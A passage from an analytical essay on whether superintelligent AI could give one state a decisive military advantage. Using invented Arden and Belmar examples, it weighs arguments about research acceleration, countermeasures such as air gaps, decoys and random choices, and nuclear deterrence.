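The speed claim is usually a prediction that AI will compress a century of technical progress into ten years or less. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century at that pace. Armies would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles in a couple more, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. New weapons and defences would together "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria". Pruet and colleagues warn that no existing institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

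Aschenbrenner asserts this rate of progress, and Pruet and colleagues suppose it as an example. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to derive it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They use a standard type of economic model in which technology advances faster when more researchers are at work, but two effects slow progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so ten times as many people produce less than ten times the progress. Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

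In the model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.75, divided by the level of technology raised to the power 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology eventually grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make technology advance ten times as fast immediately, research effort must jump to about 21.5 times its old level, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas become harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be about 620 times its old level, which averages close to a doubling every year.

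MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply that much effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches the total human effort, so it is about ten million times larger after a decade. In their model, that yields more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. They would still expect a century's worth of progress in a decade if AI's growth fell well short of that scenario.

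The model's weak point is that it treats research as thinking alone. Real research also needs laboratories, test ranges and experiments that take time to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but they doubt it would hold progress below a century's worth in a decade. They argue that AI could design far better experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and carry ideas from one science to another because it would be expert in many. They also point out that overall progress is an average, which fast fields can raise even if slow ones stand still.

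The case depends heavily on the model of research progress. If progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that can't run in parallel, extra researchers add less and less. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one such model, in which a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only a little more than tenfold. They say the case "no longer seems clear" at that point, especially since the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

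The averaging argument also supports the military case less well than the case it was made for. A century's worth of average progress could come mainly from mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where its proponents expect the largest gains. That would alarm anyone defending computer networks, but it would be little guide to how soon a navy could detect submarines, which depends on trials at sea.

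If the speed-up did reach weapons, its effect on countermeasures would be severe. In another invented example, Arden fields a new capability every 24 months and Belmar takes six months to counter it, so Belmar is exposed a quarter of the time. If the new capabilities come every 12 months, it is exposed half the time. If they come every six months, it is always exposed, because each countermeasure arrives just as the next capability appears. Belmar's exposure grows even though its countermeasures all work and take no longer to develop than before.

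At ten times the original pace, a new capability would arrive about every ten weeks, and Belmar would face two or three uncountered capabilities at any moment. To be exposed only a quarter of the time again, it would have to cut its response time from six months to about 18 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that human institutions would struggle to do this because speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. A tenfold acceleration would be like keeping the old pace while people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Even in the Covid-19 emergency, they note, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced its trial results.

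A pace of new capabilities that Belmar can manage in one domain leaves it with a gap somewhere most of the time when there are six. If Arden produces a capability every 24 months in each of six domains, on unrelated schedules, and Belmar has each domain covered 75% of the time, it has all six covered only 18% of the time (0.75 to the sixth power).

These sums rest on two assumptions that favour Arden. The first is that every new capability needs a new countermeasure, although a net that stops one kind of drone may also stop the next. The second is that Arden fields each capability as soon as its AI has designed it, which depends on Arden's own factories and officials. Aschenbrenner partly answers the second point. He suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough even before wide deployment, because they could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking. The speed claim is most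 plausible for hacking, because software needs no production line.

### Gains in one domain that help in another

A general AI might also combine these capabilities so that they do more damage together than they would separately. Better intelligence is the obvious example. A missile is useless against a target that nobody can find, and a hacker does more harm after learning which computer controls the fuel supply. Pruet and colleagues expect advantages in situational awareness to lead to advantages in operations and policy.

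Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by combining several advances. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and improved missile defences would intercept any that were left.

Suppose Belmar has 100 mobile launchers, each with one missile. Arden's sensors find half of them, and its weapons destroy half of those found, so Belmar loses 25 launchers. If Arden's sensors improve until they find 90%, Belmar loses 45, which is 20 more. Now suppose Arden's weapons also improve and destroy 90% of the launchers found. Belmar would lose 45 with the old sensors and 81 with the new ones, so the same improvement in sensors now adds 36 launchers to Belmar's losses instead of 20.

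The effect spreads to missile defence. Suppose that each surviving missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and that Arden fires two interceptors at every object. With the old sensors and weapons, 75 missiles survive and Arden needs 1,500 interceptors. With the new ones, 19 survive and it needs 380. Each decoy still draws two interceptors, but Arden needs only about a quarter as many in total because fewer of Belmar's missiles survive to release decoys. Progress in one domain can therefore remove most of a countermeasure's value in another, even if the opponent finds no way round the countermeasure itself.

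The same multiplication can work in Belmar's favour. If Belmar hides its launchers so well that Arden finds only 10% of them, it loses at most ten, however good Arden's weapons are. Arden needs finding, destroying and intercepting all to work, so one strong countermeasure can spoil the whole attack. With the railway, Arden had several alternative ways to stop it and needed only a single gap. The breadth argument is much stronger when the leader has alternative routes to its goal than when it needs several steps to succeed in succession.

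Better planning could also add to all the other abilities. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. If Arden's AI can reliably plan eight decisions ahead and Belmar's planners only five, Arden can catch Belmar in a trap that closes at the sixth decision, but would see the same trap coming. Looking one decision further ahead helps only when it reveals how a trap closes, so the advantage grows in jumps. Arden could also provoke a countermeasure that is itself a trap. For example, it might jam Belmar's radios so that Belmar moves its messages to buried cables that all pass through the same two junctions.

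AI might also weaken the secrecy that many countermeasures depend on. The RAF hesitated to use its foil strips because Germany could copy the idea as soon as it saw them. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could discover technical secrets by reasoning alone. Human researchers have done this before. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, now a standard method of encryption, and kept it secret for years before other researchers independently discovered and published it. If an AI worked out Belmar's planned countermeasure in the same way, the countermeasure might be obsolete before Belmar used it.

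Meanwhile, Belmar might get less warning of new weapons if Arden did more of its research by computer. Pruet and colleagues note that a rival may find it almost impossible to detect advances made inside a small data centre. In the past, opponents learned about new weapons from test flights, intercepted signals and wreckage. Arden would still have to build and test most kinds of weapon somewhere.

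Pruet and colleagues' best example of progress crossing from one field to another concerns superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Superconducting detectors are extremely sensitive to the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a submarine's metal hull, but they must be kept very cold. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make such detectors easier to deploy. A discovery in materials science could thus help expose the submarines that several countries rely on for nuclear deterrence. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. More generally, they say there are very few measurements of how AI affects science and no sound way to project the effect.

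### What a decisive advantage would require

The breadth, speed and combination of a general AI's capabilities could leave a rival in serious trouble without leaving it helpless. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage: a very rapid leap in military capability and the undermining of nuclear deterrents. A gradual rise would be enough only if other states let one country carry on alone, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely.

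Katzke and Futerman state that they assume these conditions and do not argue for them. They aim to show that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even if its supporters were right about the military value of superintelligence. Their paper therefore explains which conditions the argument depends on, but it is not evidence that they will hold.

Supporters have done more to defend the first condition than the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a worked model of faster research, and Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI that is substantially superhuman. Both arguments are about knowledge and intelligence, but the condition is about military capability, so the leader would also have to turn its discoveries into working forces before its rivals catch up. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many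 frictions that could slow things down", but he judges, without giving a supporting calculation, that a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome them within years.

Supporters mostly argue for the second condition by listing technologies that would meet it if they worked. Aschenbrenner says it "seems likely" that superintelligence could eliminate an adversary's nuclear forces in advance, and names sensors, drones and interceptors as the means. Hendrycks and colleagues say AIs "might" be able to find all of an opponent's mobile launchers. None of them estimates how many weapons would escape, although the second condition depends on that number.

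In the invented example, Arden's improved sensors and weapons left Belmar with 19 missiles. If Arden's defences then stopped 90% of the warheads, about two would still get through. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China today but is unwilling to risk losing a major city in one. Even with better technology at every stage, Arden would have to decide whether victory was worth losing two cities.

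## The case that cheap countermeasures would still work

The calculations that favoured Arden assumed that each new weapon makes the last countermeasure useless. That assumption holds for a jammer, but other countermeasures rely on limits that apply to every attacker, however intelligent. If Belmar can base its defence on one of those limits, it does not have to invent as fast as Arden, and it may not need advanced AI at all.

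James Fearon lists several such limits in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do than to guess what it could, and he admits that his bounds are loose. In a RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Edward Geist and Alvin Moon attempt a preliminary framework for finding such limits. They discuss constraints from physics and from computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger.

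### Physical law and the air gap

Ordinary physical limits are more useful to a defender than Fearon's example, which is that no AI will invent faster-than-light travel. A computer can respond only to signals that reach it. Engineers exploit this with an air gap, keeping a computer physically separate from outside networks, as Belmar did with its railway signals. Dumbacher (2025) argues more generally in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AI is an information technology, so it has military effects only through hardware or infrastructure.

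Air gaps protect control systems, such as those of a power station, a railway or a missile launcher. They can cost little more than removing a cable and paying people to do by hand what the network used to do. In his essay for Perry World House, Alex Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way to get round air gaps.

Attackers have sometimes reached computers that are cut off from the internet, though. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick. A signal cannot reach a computer without a path, but a working plant's software updates, spare parts and visiting contractors can each provide one.

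### A private coin toss

Fearon's next limit is chance, as in the general's private coin toss. A coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so a computer with exact enough measurements of the toss could in principle predict the result. The AI doesn't have those measurements, and it won't get them by being more intelligent.

Suppose a commander in Belmar has to send a convoy to a besieged town and can use any of four roads. He assigns one road to each of the four possible results of two coin tosses, then tosses a coin twice to choose. Each road has a one in four chance of being chosen. Even if Arden's AI has read everything the commander ever wrote, its prediction before the order goes out will be right one time in four, no better than a random guess. If Arden can block only one road, three convoys in four get through.

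The coin toss protects the commander's choice of route only while that choice stays secret. Once he gives the order, drivers learn the route, fuel trucks move and the convoy appears where drones can see it. Suppose the journey takes five hours, Arden's drones identify the road after one hour, and its ambush force needs three more hours to get there. The force arrives with an hour to spare, and the coin toss has gained Belmar nothing. If the force needs five hours instead, it arrives too late and the convoy gets through.

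Better surveillance therefore helps Arden a great deal, even though Arden still can't predict the coin. If Arden identifies the road in time on 80% of trips and guesses on the rest, it meets the convoy 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). Belmar can try to lower that figure by tossing again at a crossroads halfway, or by sending empty convoys along the other three roads. If Arden can't tell the four convoys apart, its chance of meeting the real one returns to one in four. None of this helps Belmar if Arden has enough forces to block every road.

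Weisiger applies the same idea to war in general. Opponents learn to be unpredictable by adopting mixed strategies, in which they choose among several moves with set probabilities. Against such an opponent, he argues, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. His example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had recognised the real attack sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

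This is a good argument that victory wouldn't be certain, but it is less persuasive to a leader who is content to win most of the time. Randomisation prevents the AI from exploiting a pattern, but it doesn't make the odds even. An AI that chose slightly better gambles in hundreds of small engagements could still win a war.

### Missing information

Intelligence cannot draw correct conclusions from facts it cannot obtain, and coin tosses are only one example of this limit. Fearon doubts that an AGI could predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a particular year, any more than it could predict next week's winning lottery number. The forum essay *The Power of Intelligence* explains the physical reason. In a chaotic system, atomic-scale uncertainties can grow until they change the motion of large objects, and nobody can measure the starting point precisely enough to eliminate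 those uncertainties.

Belmar should therefore keep useful facts out of Arden's reach. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. The purest version is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which the two sides use once and destroy. Suppose Arden intercepts the letters QXVB. One possible key turns them into WEST and another into EAST, and both keys are equally likely. A faster computer does not help, because the intercepted letters contain no evidence about which word is right. The pad protects the content of messages, but Arden may still learn something from when and where Belmar sends them.

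Missing information also makes it hard for an attacker to know whether a plan will work. Fearon points out that a complicated surprise attack on a well-protected force happens once, if at all, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If the attack takes 1,000 steps that must all work, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of success, the whole plan has only a 37% chance. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about Belmar's forces, and Fearon thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether its forecast was any better than a human one.

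As the defender, Belmar has an advantage. Lin (2025) observes in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that the defender generally knows its own equipment better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. The attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures the defender has chosen. The defender must keep this information secret, but it doesn't need better AI than the attacker has.

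Uncertainty among Arden's leaders protects Belmar only if they notice it and care about it. A cautious leader who cannot trust a forecast will probably hold back, but one who has watched the AI succeed repeatedly at other things may attack anyway.

### Decoys and the limits of computation

If Arden could collect enough data, it might overcome some of this uncertainty. American officers have long hoped to do so. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Geist quotes him in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the book Lin's article reviews. Geist argues that computers have repeatedly fallen short of such hopes for reasons rooted in theoretical computer science, so better machines will not necessarily fulfil them.

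The first of his two reasons is that some of the data will be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy agent has planted false reports. To use such data, an analyst needs a theory of which reports to discount. More data can't settle which theory is right if that data might also be false.

Geist's second reason concerns sensor fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Each new report rules out some possible pictures, but the computer also has to reconcile it with all the others, and he argues that the computing needed can grow faster than anyone can supply it. A problem is called intractable when even an extremely powerful machine would take far too long to solve it for the answer to be useful.

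This can happen in tracking. Suppose Arden's satellites photograph ten identical trucks at noon, at one o'clock and at two. To follow the trucks, a computer has to match each one to the same truck in the next picture. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in two pictures, and software can find the best match quickly without trying them all. With three pictures there are about 13 trillion combinations, and if the clues in all three have to be weighed together, computer scientists know of no method that finds the best one quickly in every case. A machine that could check every combination for ten trucks would have to be nearly 600 million times faster to check them all for fourteen in the same time.

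This supports using decoys as a countermeasure. Every dummy truck adds to the number of possible pictures of the battlefield, and if the dummies are good enough, they hide the location of the real trucks. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning over attempts to see everything on the battlefield. According to Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book, the "fog-of-war machines" it describes would combine fake images, false radio signals and deceptive radar echoes with enough information to overwhelm whoever has to interpret it.

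Some of these tools would use AI, and Lin reports that Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Tools that depend on AI are less useful to a state with no advanced AI, but the hider's AI need not be as good as the seeker's if making a convincing fake is much easier than detecting one. Wooden and inflatable dummies need no AI, although they are easier to recognise.

### Whether hard problems protect real forces

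Geist's argument would be very powerful if it meant that no AI could ever find a well-hidden force. Fearon reads him as making nearly as strong a claim about one task, a surprise attack that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) contrasts Geist's caution with the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence might make such an attack possible.

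But results about intractability usually concern the hardest version of a problem. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mainly describe methods guaranteed to solve every version. Real trucks follow roads, stop for fuel and cannot move 200 kilometres in an hour. These limits rule out most of the 13 trillion combinations before the computer starts. Tracking software has handled such problems for decades by using approximations.

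Lin raises both points in his largely admiring review. A commander may meet only average cases, in which the system works well. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and it often takes far less computing. Some approximate methods guarantee, for example, a result at least half as good as the best possible one. If the best search plan would find 80 of Belmar's 100 guns, a method with that guarantee would find at least 40. Belmar could lose the battle if it lost 40 guns in a day. Lin warns that these methods often depend on simplifying assumptions, and the guarantee no longer holds if the assumptions are wrong.

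Geist's defenders can reply that Belmar knows somebody is looking for its guns and can arrange them to be as confusing as possible, so Arden does not face a random problem. This approach works extremely well in encryption, where designers deliberately create problems that seem to be hard for nearly every choice of key. Belmar has much less control over guns in a forest. If a dummy gun is colder than a real one, or no truck ever supplies it, the computer can identify it as a fake without considering any combinations. Belmar would have to copy every feature that Arden's sensors can detect, and it may not know what those features are.

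So a real army can't count on worst-case intractability to keep it hidden. Good deception will still slow a search and leave the searcher unsure whether it has found everything. How much this helps depends on how many losses the hider can bear. It helps a great deal if only a few weapons need to survive, as might be true of a nuclear deterrent, but gives limited help to an army that must keep most of its guns.

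### Threat and response

Fearon uses an imaginary exchange to show how debates about superintelligence go wrong. Someone suggests that an AGI could break into the network that controls another country's nuclear weapons, and Fearon answers that the country should rigorously air-gap it. The other person replies that the AGI might brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or even the country's leaders. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in such a world. He answers only "That would really be something" when the exchange eventually reaches an AGI that can detect every attempt to smuggle a bomb across a border.

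This repeats his Calvinball complaint that nothing stops the threats from escalating. He adds that assuming an AI without limits would not justify a race to build it first. He argues that no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers, so the only rational policy would be to destroy all research of this kind immediately, everywhere. People who want their country to win the race therefore have to assume an AI with limits and say what those limits are.

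However, Fearon's exchange goes from air gaps to brainwashing and skips the ordinary espionage in between, such as bribery, blackmail or a phone call in a faked version of a superior's voice. These methods already work on some people, and they might work better for an AI that could study thousands of officers and write persuasively to each of them.

Belmar can defend against some of this simply by requiring two people for any dangerous action. Suppose 20 officers can each connect an outside device to an air-gapped system, and Arden has an independent 5% chance of corrupting each of them. Its chance of corrupting at least one is 64%. If the officers work in ten fixed pairs and both members of a pair have to agree, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The rule helps much less if one trick, such as a convincing false order, could fool both members of a pair.

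Advocates of the generality argument have a better reply than brainwashing. They can say that superior intelligence is valuable because it supplies methods nobody has thought of, so a list of known threats and responses proves little. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes this point carefully, although it treats AI that could exceed supposedly hard limits as out of scope. It says such an AI would probably leave the limits intact and find unexpected ways to undermine the assumptions of the systems that rely on them.

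The one-time pad, for example, has always been mathematically secure, provided that each key is used only once. The Soviet Union broke that condition in the early 1940s, without realising that anyone would notice, when its workers printed duplicate copies of thousands of pad pages. As a result, American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

A comment on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that the unpredictability caused by chaos did not stop people from travelling to the moon or surviving in Antarctica, because they learned which regularities they could rely on. Similarly, an AI that can't predict a coin toss might still understand armies much better than any general does, and it would look for a plan that worked however the coin landed.

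Fearon is right that anyone who claims an AI could get past a countermeasure has to give some account of how. "The AI will find a way" applies equally to every defence, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. But the advocates are right that Belmar can't list every way its assumptions might fail, so Belmar should put most trust in measures with few conditions. A coin toss requires only that nobody sees or reveals the result, whereas an air gap at a working power station depends on how every employee and contractor behaves and what is on every device they bring in.

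### Dispersal and prepared defences

Weisiger's battlefield argument relies more on the difficulty of attacking a competent opponent than on strict limits. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so armies spread out and hide. They use infantry, armour and artillery together, and give up ground to gain time. An attacker who breaks through the first line has to cross more ground under fire. Weisiger accepts that an AGI might find the most efficient route through such defences, but he expects it to be "far from free".

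Distance gives the defender time to respond. If Arden's vehicles average ten kilometres an hour across damaged roads and minefields, a 60-kilometre advance takes at least six hours, even if the AI planned it in a second. Belmar can use those hours to bring up reserves. Fearon guesses that AGI would generally favour the defence in land warfare if more than one state had it, because better targeting is particularly dangerous to troops who must leave cover and cross open ground.

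Dispersal protects vehicles less than it used to, however. Spreading 100 vehicles over 100 sites forces an attacker with expensive weapons to spend far more than it would to hit one crowded depot. But 100 of Ukraine's $600 drones would cost only about $60,000. Scattered vehicles now depend largely on concealment, which raises the problems of sensors and decoys again. Weisiger concedes that drone swarms or a fully visible battlefield might remove some of the conditions that make offensives so difficult today.

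He expects defenders to adapt, as both sides have done in Ukraine, and heavy equipment losses to constrain even the side with AGI. That side would have to replace its drones and vehicles constantly, so the rate of resupply would limit what its intelligence could achieve. But the opponent he has in mind is an advanced military without AGI. He says the Iraq War showed what happens when an unprepared army fights a conventional war against an elite one. His argument gives Belmar hope only if it already has modern weapons, trained troops, and enough industry to replace its losses.

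In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), the RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller turn similar ideas into a policy for the United States. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. The two main parts of their plan are to make the US AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces even as those forces change rapidly. The plan aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible. It is not intended to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

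Other RAND authors also favour resilience. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining it with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) discusses accidents involving AI and suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

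Rideout shows that serious strategists think counters to AI-enabled forces are worth paying for before anyone knows exactly what those forces will be. It doesn't test whether a state can manage without comparable AI, because the United States is one of the leaders and could use its own AI to develop the counters. Belmar could copy the resilience part of the plan more easily than the part that requires keeping up with a rapidly changing opponent.

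### What the measures cost

Many of these countermeasures are cheap to buy but inefficient to use. Randomising between a good road and a poor one, for example, means sometimes taking the poor one. Suppose Belmar can send 100 tons of supplies along the good road or 50 tons along the poor one, and Arden can ambush only one of them. An ambushed convoy delivers nothing. If Belmar always takes the good road, Arden will learn to wait there.

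Belmar does best by taking the good road a third of the time. If Arden watches the good road, Belmar delivers 50 tons on the other two-thirds of trips. If Arden watches the poor road, Belmar delivers 100 tons on a third of trips. The average is 33 tons per trip in both cases, and Arden can't lower it, however intelligent it is, unless it learns Belmar's choice in advance. But without the threat of ambush, Belmar could deliver 100 tons on every trip. A single ambush force has cut its deliveries by two-thirds and made it use the poor road most of the time.

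Air gaps and printed codes cause delays. An order that takes seconds by network may take two hours by motorcycle, and the situation can change before it arrives. Somebody has to print and guard the code tables, deliver them to every unit and replace them when a unit loses its copy. Belmar also has to install software fixes by hand, so its isolated computers may keep running old programs with known faults. Fearon recommends redundant communications, which help when one channel fails but give Belmar more equipment to protect.

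Dispersal makes it harder for forces to act together. Suppose Belmar hides 60 tanks in pairs at 30 sites, some 40 kilometres from where it needs to counterattack. A messenger takes perhaps an hour to reach the furthest tanks, which then need two hours to arrive at 20 kilometres an hour. Arden can see them while they move, and they are vulnerable once they gather. If Arden can strengthen a captured position in less than three hours, Belmar may survive the attack but be unable to retake the ground.

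Some of these disadvantages begin before any fighting. Fearon observes that an army worried about intruders in its computers can't tell whether a failure is an enemy attack or its own mistake, and so loses confidence in its ability to carry out complicated operations. If both sides have this worry, he suggests, it could make war slightly less likely, because starting one would look riskier. If only Belmar has it, Belmar will already be sending its orders by motorcycle, so Arden gains from its hacking capability even if it never uses it.

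## Nuclear retaliation and attacks on the AI itself

Air gaps, decoys and printed codes each stop only some kinds of attack, so Belmar would need many such defences against an opponent that was ahead in every domain. Two general countermeasures might make them unnecessary, and neither requires Belmar to understand how Arden's newest weapons work. Belmar could threaten to destroy Arden's cities if Arden invaded, whatever weapons the invaders used. Or it could attack the data centres, chip factories and power supplies that all of Arden's AI capabilities depend on.

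### Secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. States usually achieve this by spreading their weapons among submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hardened silos, so that an attacker would have to destroy several different kinds of target at once. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly because a state could use them on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army, and less because of their explosive power.

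Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half the population of South Korea, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, a state like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it depose the Kim family or even stop them from building weapons. Fearon concludes that the wealth and battlefield equipment a country gained from AGI would help it little more than those extra warheads in invading a nuclear-armed state.

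However, nobody had invaded North Korea in the 53 years between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is close enough to the border to be dangerously exposed to ordinary missiles. The example shows that a poor country can deter rich ones, but not how much nuclear weapons contribute to that deterrence. Fearon's case rests more on the reasoning that an invader would have to be willing to lose some of its own cities, which better tanks or drones do not change.

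Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Any other state would have to trust an ally to retaliate on its behalf or rely on the cheaper measures despite their drawbacks.

### What a disarming strike would need

Arden could escape the threat by destroying Belmar's nuclear weapons before Belmar used them, which strategists call a disarming or "splendid" first strike. Suppose Belmar has 60 hidden launchers and Arden has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, Arden's chance of destroying all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 5%. At 99% per launcher, the chance is still only about 55%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, Arden would need a success rate above 99.8% per launcher.

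Missile defences would improve these odds. The last column of this table assumes that Arden's interceptors independently stop 90% of the warheads that Belmar fires:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive, on average | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% | 99% |

The table partly supports the dominance camp. Combined with good defences, a first strike that would almost certainly leave Belmar with something to fire still gives Arden a 74% chance of escaping unharmed. But Belmar can use decoys against the defences, which are the weaker half of the combination. If the decoys cut the interception rate from 90% to 50%, Arden's chance of escaping unharmed in the first row falls from 74% to 22%.

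Arden's leaders would also have to believe their AI's estimate of the success rate. Suppose the estimate is 99%, but they think the true rate is equally likely to be 90%. With the 90% defences, their chance of escaping unharmed is 94% if the AI is right and 55% if it is wrong, which averages to 74%. Their uncertainty, which they can't resolve by rehearsing the attack, raises the risk of losing at least one city from about 6% to 26%.

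Partly for this reason, Fearon thinks it unlikely that a leader would launch a first strike in cold blood just because the odds had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire. Even a modest improvement in first-strike capability could make that fear worse.

### One failure that stops every launch

The calculation treats the 60 launchers as separate problems, but they all need an order to fire. If Arden could block that order, it would not matter how well Belmar had hidden them.

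Suppose Arden has a 30% chance of completely disabling Belmar's command system, and otherwise has to hunt the launchers with a 95% success rate against each one. Its chance of preventing any retaliation is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.046, or about 33%, compared with about 5% from hunting alone. To reach 33% by hunting alone, it would have to raise its success rate against each launcher to about 98.2%. An attacker with superhuman hacking skills would therefore probably do better to focus on the command system, which can have many parts to attack. Modern War Institute cites an estimate that the American system for nuclear command and communications consists of more than 250 separate systems on the ground, under the sea, in the air and in space.

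Fearon replies that such a failure would be temporary. Belmar's engineers would start to restore communications at once, so Arden would have to destroy the launchers or overthrow the government before they finished. If the failure lasted six hours, Arden would need both a 30% chance of disabling Belmar's communications and the means to find 60 launchers in that time.

Belmar can also arrange in advance for its forces to act without a new order. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter is kept in a safe, where no hacker can reach it. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would automatically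 launch a nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangered its command system.

Arrangements like these make the attacker's best option very dangerous, because cutting Belmar's communications might cause the launch that Arden wanted to prevent. They also endanger everyone else, because a crew that loses contact through a software fault may not be able to tell the fault from an attack. Belmar could use letters and automatic launch without advanced AI, but it would be accepting a higher risk of accidental nuclear war.

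Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If Arden's software has never encountered a certain type of dummy launcher, the same mistake could spoil dozens of strikes at once. The 95% figure in the example, which assumes the strikes are independent, would then be far too optimistic.

### Submarines, missile defence and other routes

People who expect AI to defeat nuclear deterrents usually begin with submarines, because they are the hardest part of most arsenals to find. The Modern War Institute describes sensors that might detect the slight temperature changes or faint wakes that submarines leave. Groups of undersea drones could also wait at narrow straits and follow submarines as they pass, which Chinese analysts have suggested doing to American ones.

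The hider can also use drones. A small underwater vehicle can imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, and a few dozen of them would give Arden's sensors many false tracks to follow. Fearon reports a stranger idea from Andrew Lim, his co-author on deterrence. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign ship could follow them. This would protect the submarines from drones and sonar, but not from a satellite that could see through water, since a lake would be easier to search than an ocean.

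Missile defence can be very expensive to run against decoys, as the Cold War showed. Even if AI solved that problem, a state could still use the other delivery methods that Fearon lists. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre on the way to their targets, and a fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead briefly into orbit, so the defender can't tell where it will come down. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean beneath any missile defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities before a war, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

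In June 2025 Ukrainian agents smuggled attack drones deep into Russia by truck and launched them at airfields. Fearon cites the raid to support his point about delivery. But the drones hit long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, so the raid also supports Aschenbrenner's idea that small drones could sabotage a nuclear force from close by.

Time is a harder problem for Fearon's argument than physics. Russia's worries about American missile defence grew when the United States left the treaty limiting it in 2002, and Vladimir Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018, nearly 16 years later. If Arden's AI compressed a century of military science into a decade, an answer that took 16 years would be far too late. Smuggling would be quicker, but Belmar would have to trust a few agents with nuclear weapons in a foreign city, and Arden might start a war if it found one of the weapons.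 Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken existing forces for a while and that restoring them could be costly and dangerous. A state that already has more weapons, hiding places and delivery methods than it needs today is much better placed than one that plans to add them later.

### What retaliation does not deter

Nuclear retaliation is a general countermeasure to invasion, but not to everything a stronger state might do. If Belmar used nuclear weapons against an opponent that could strike back, it would destroy itself, so Arden will believe the threat only when Belmar's survival is at stake.

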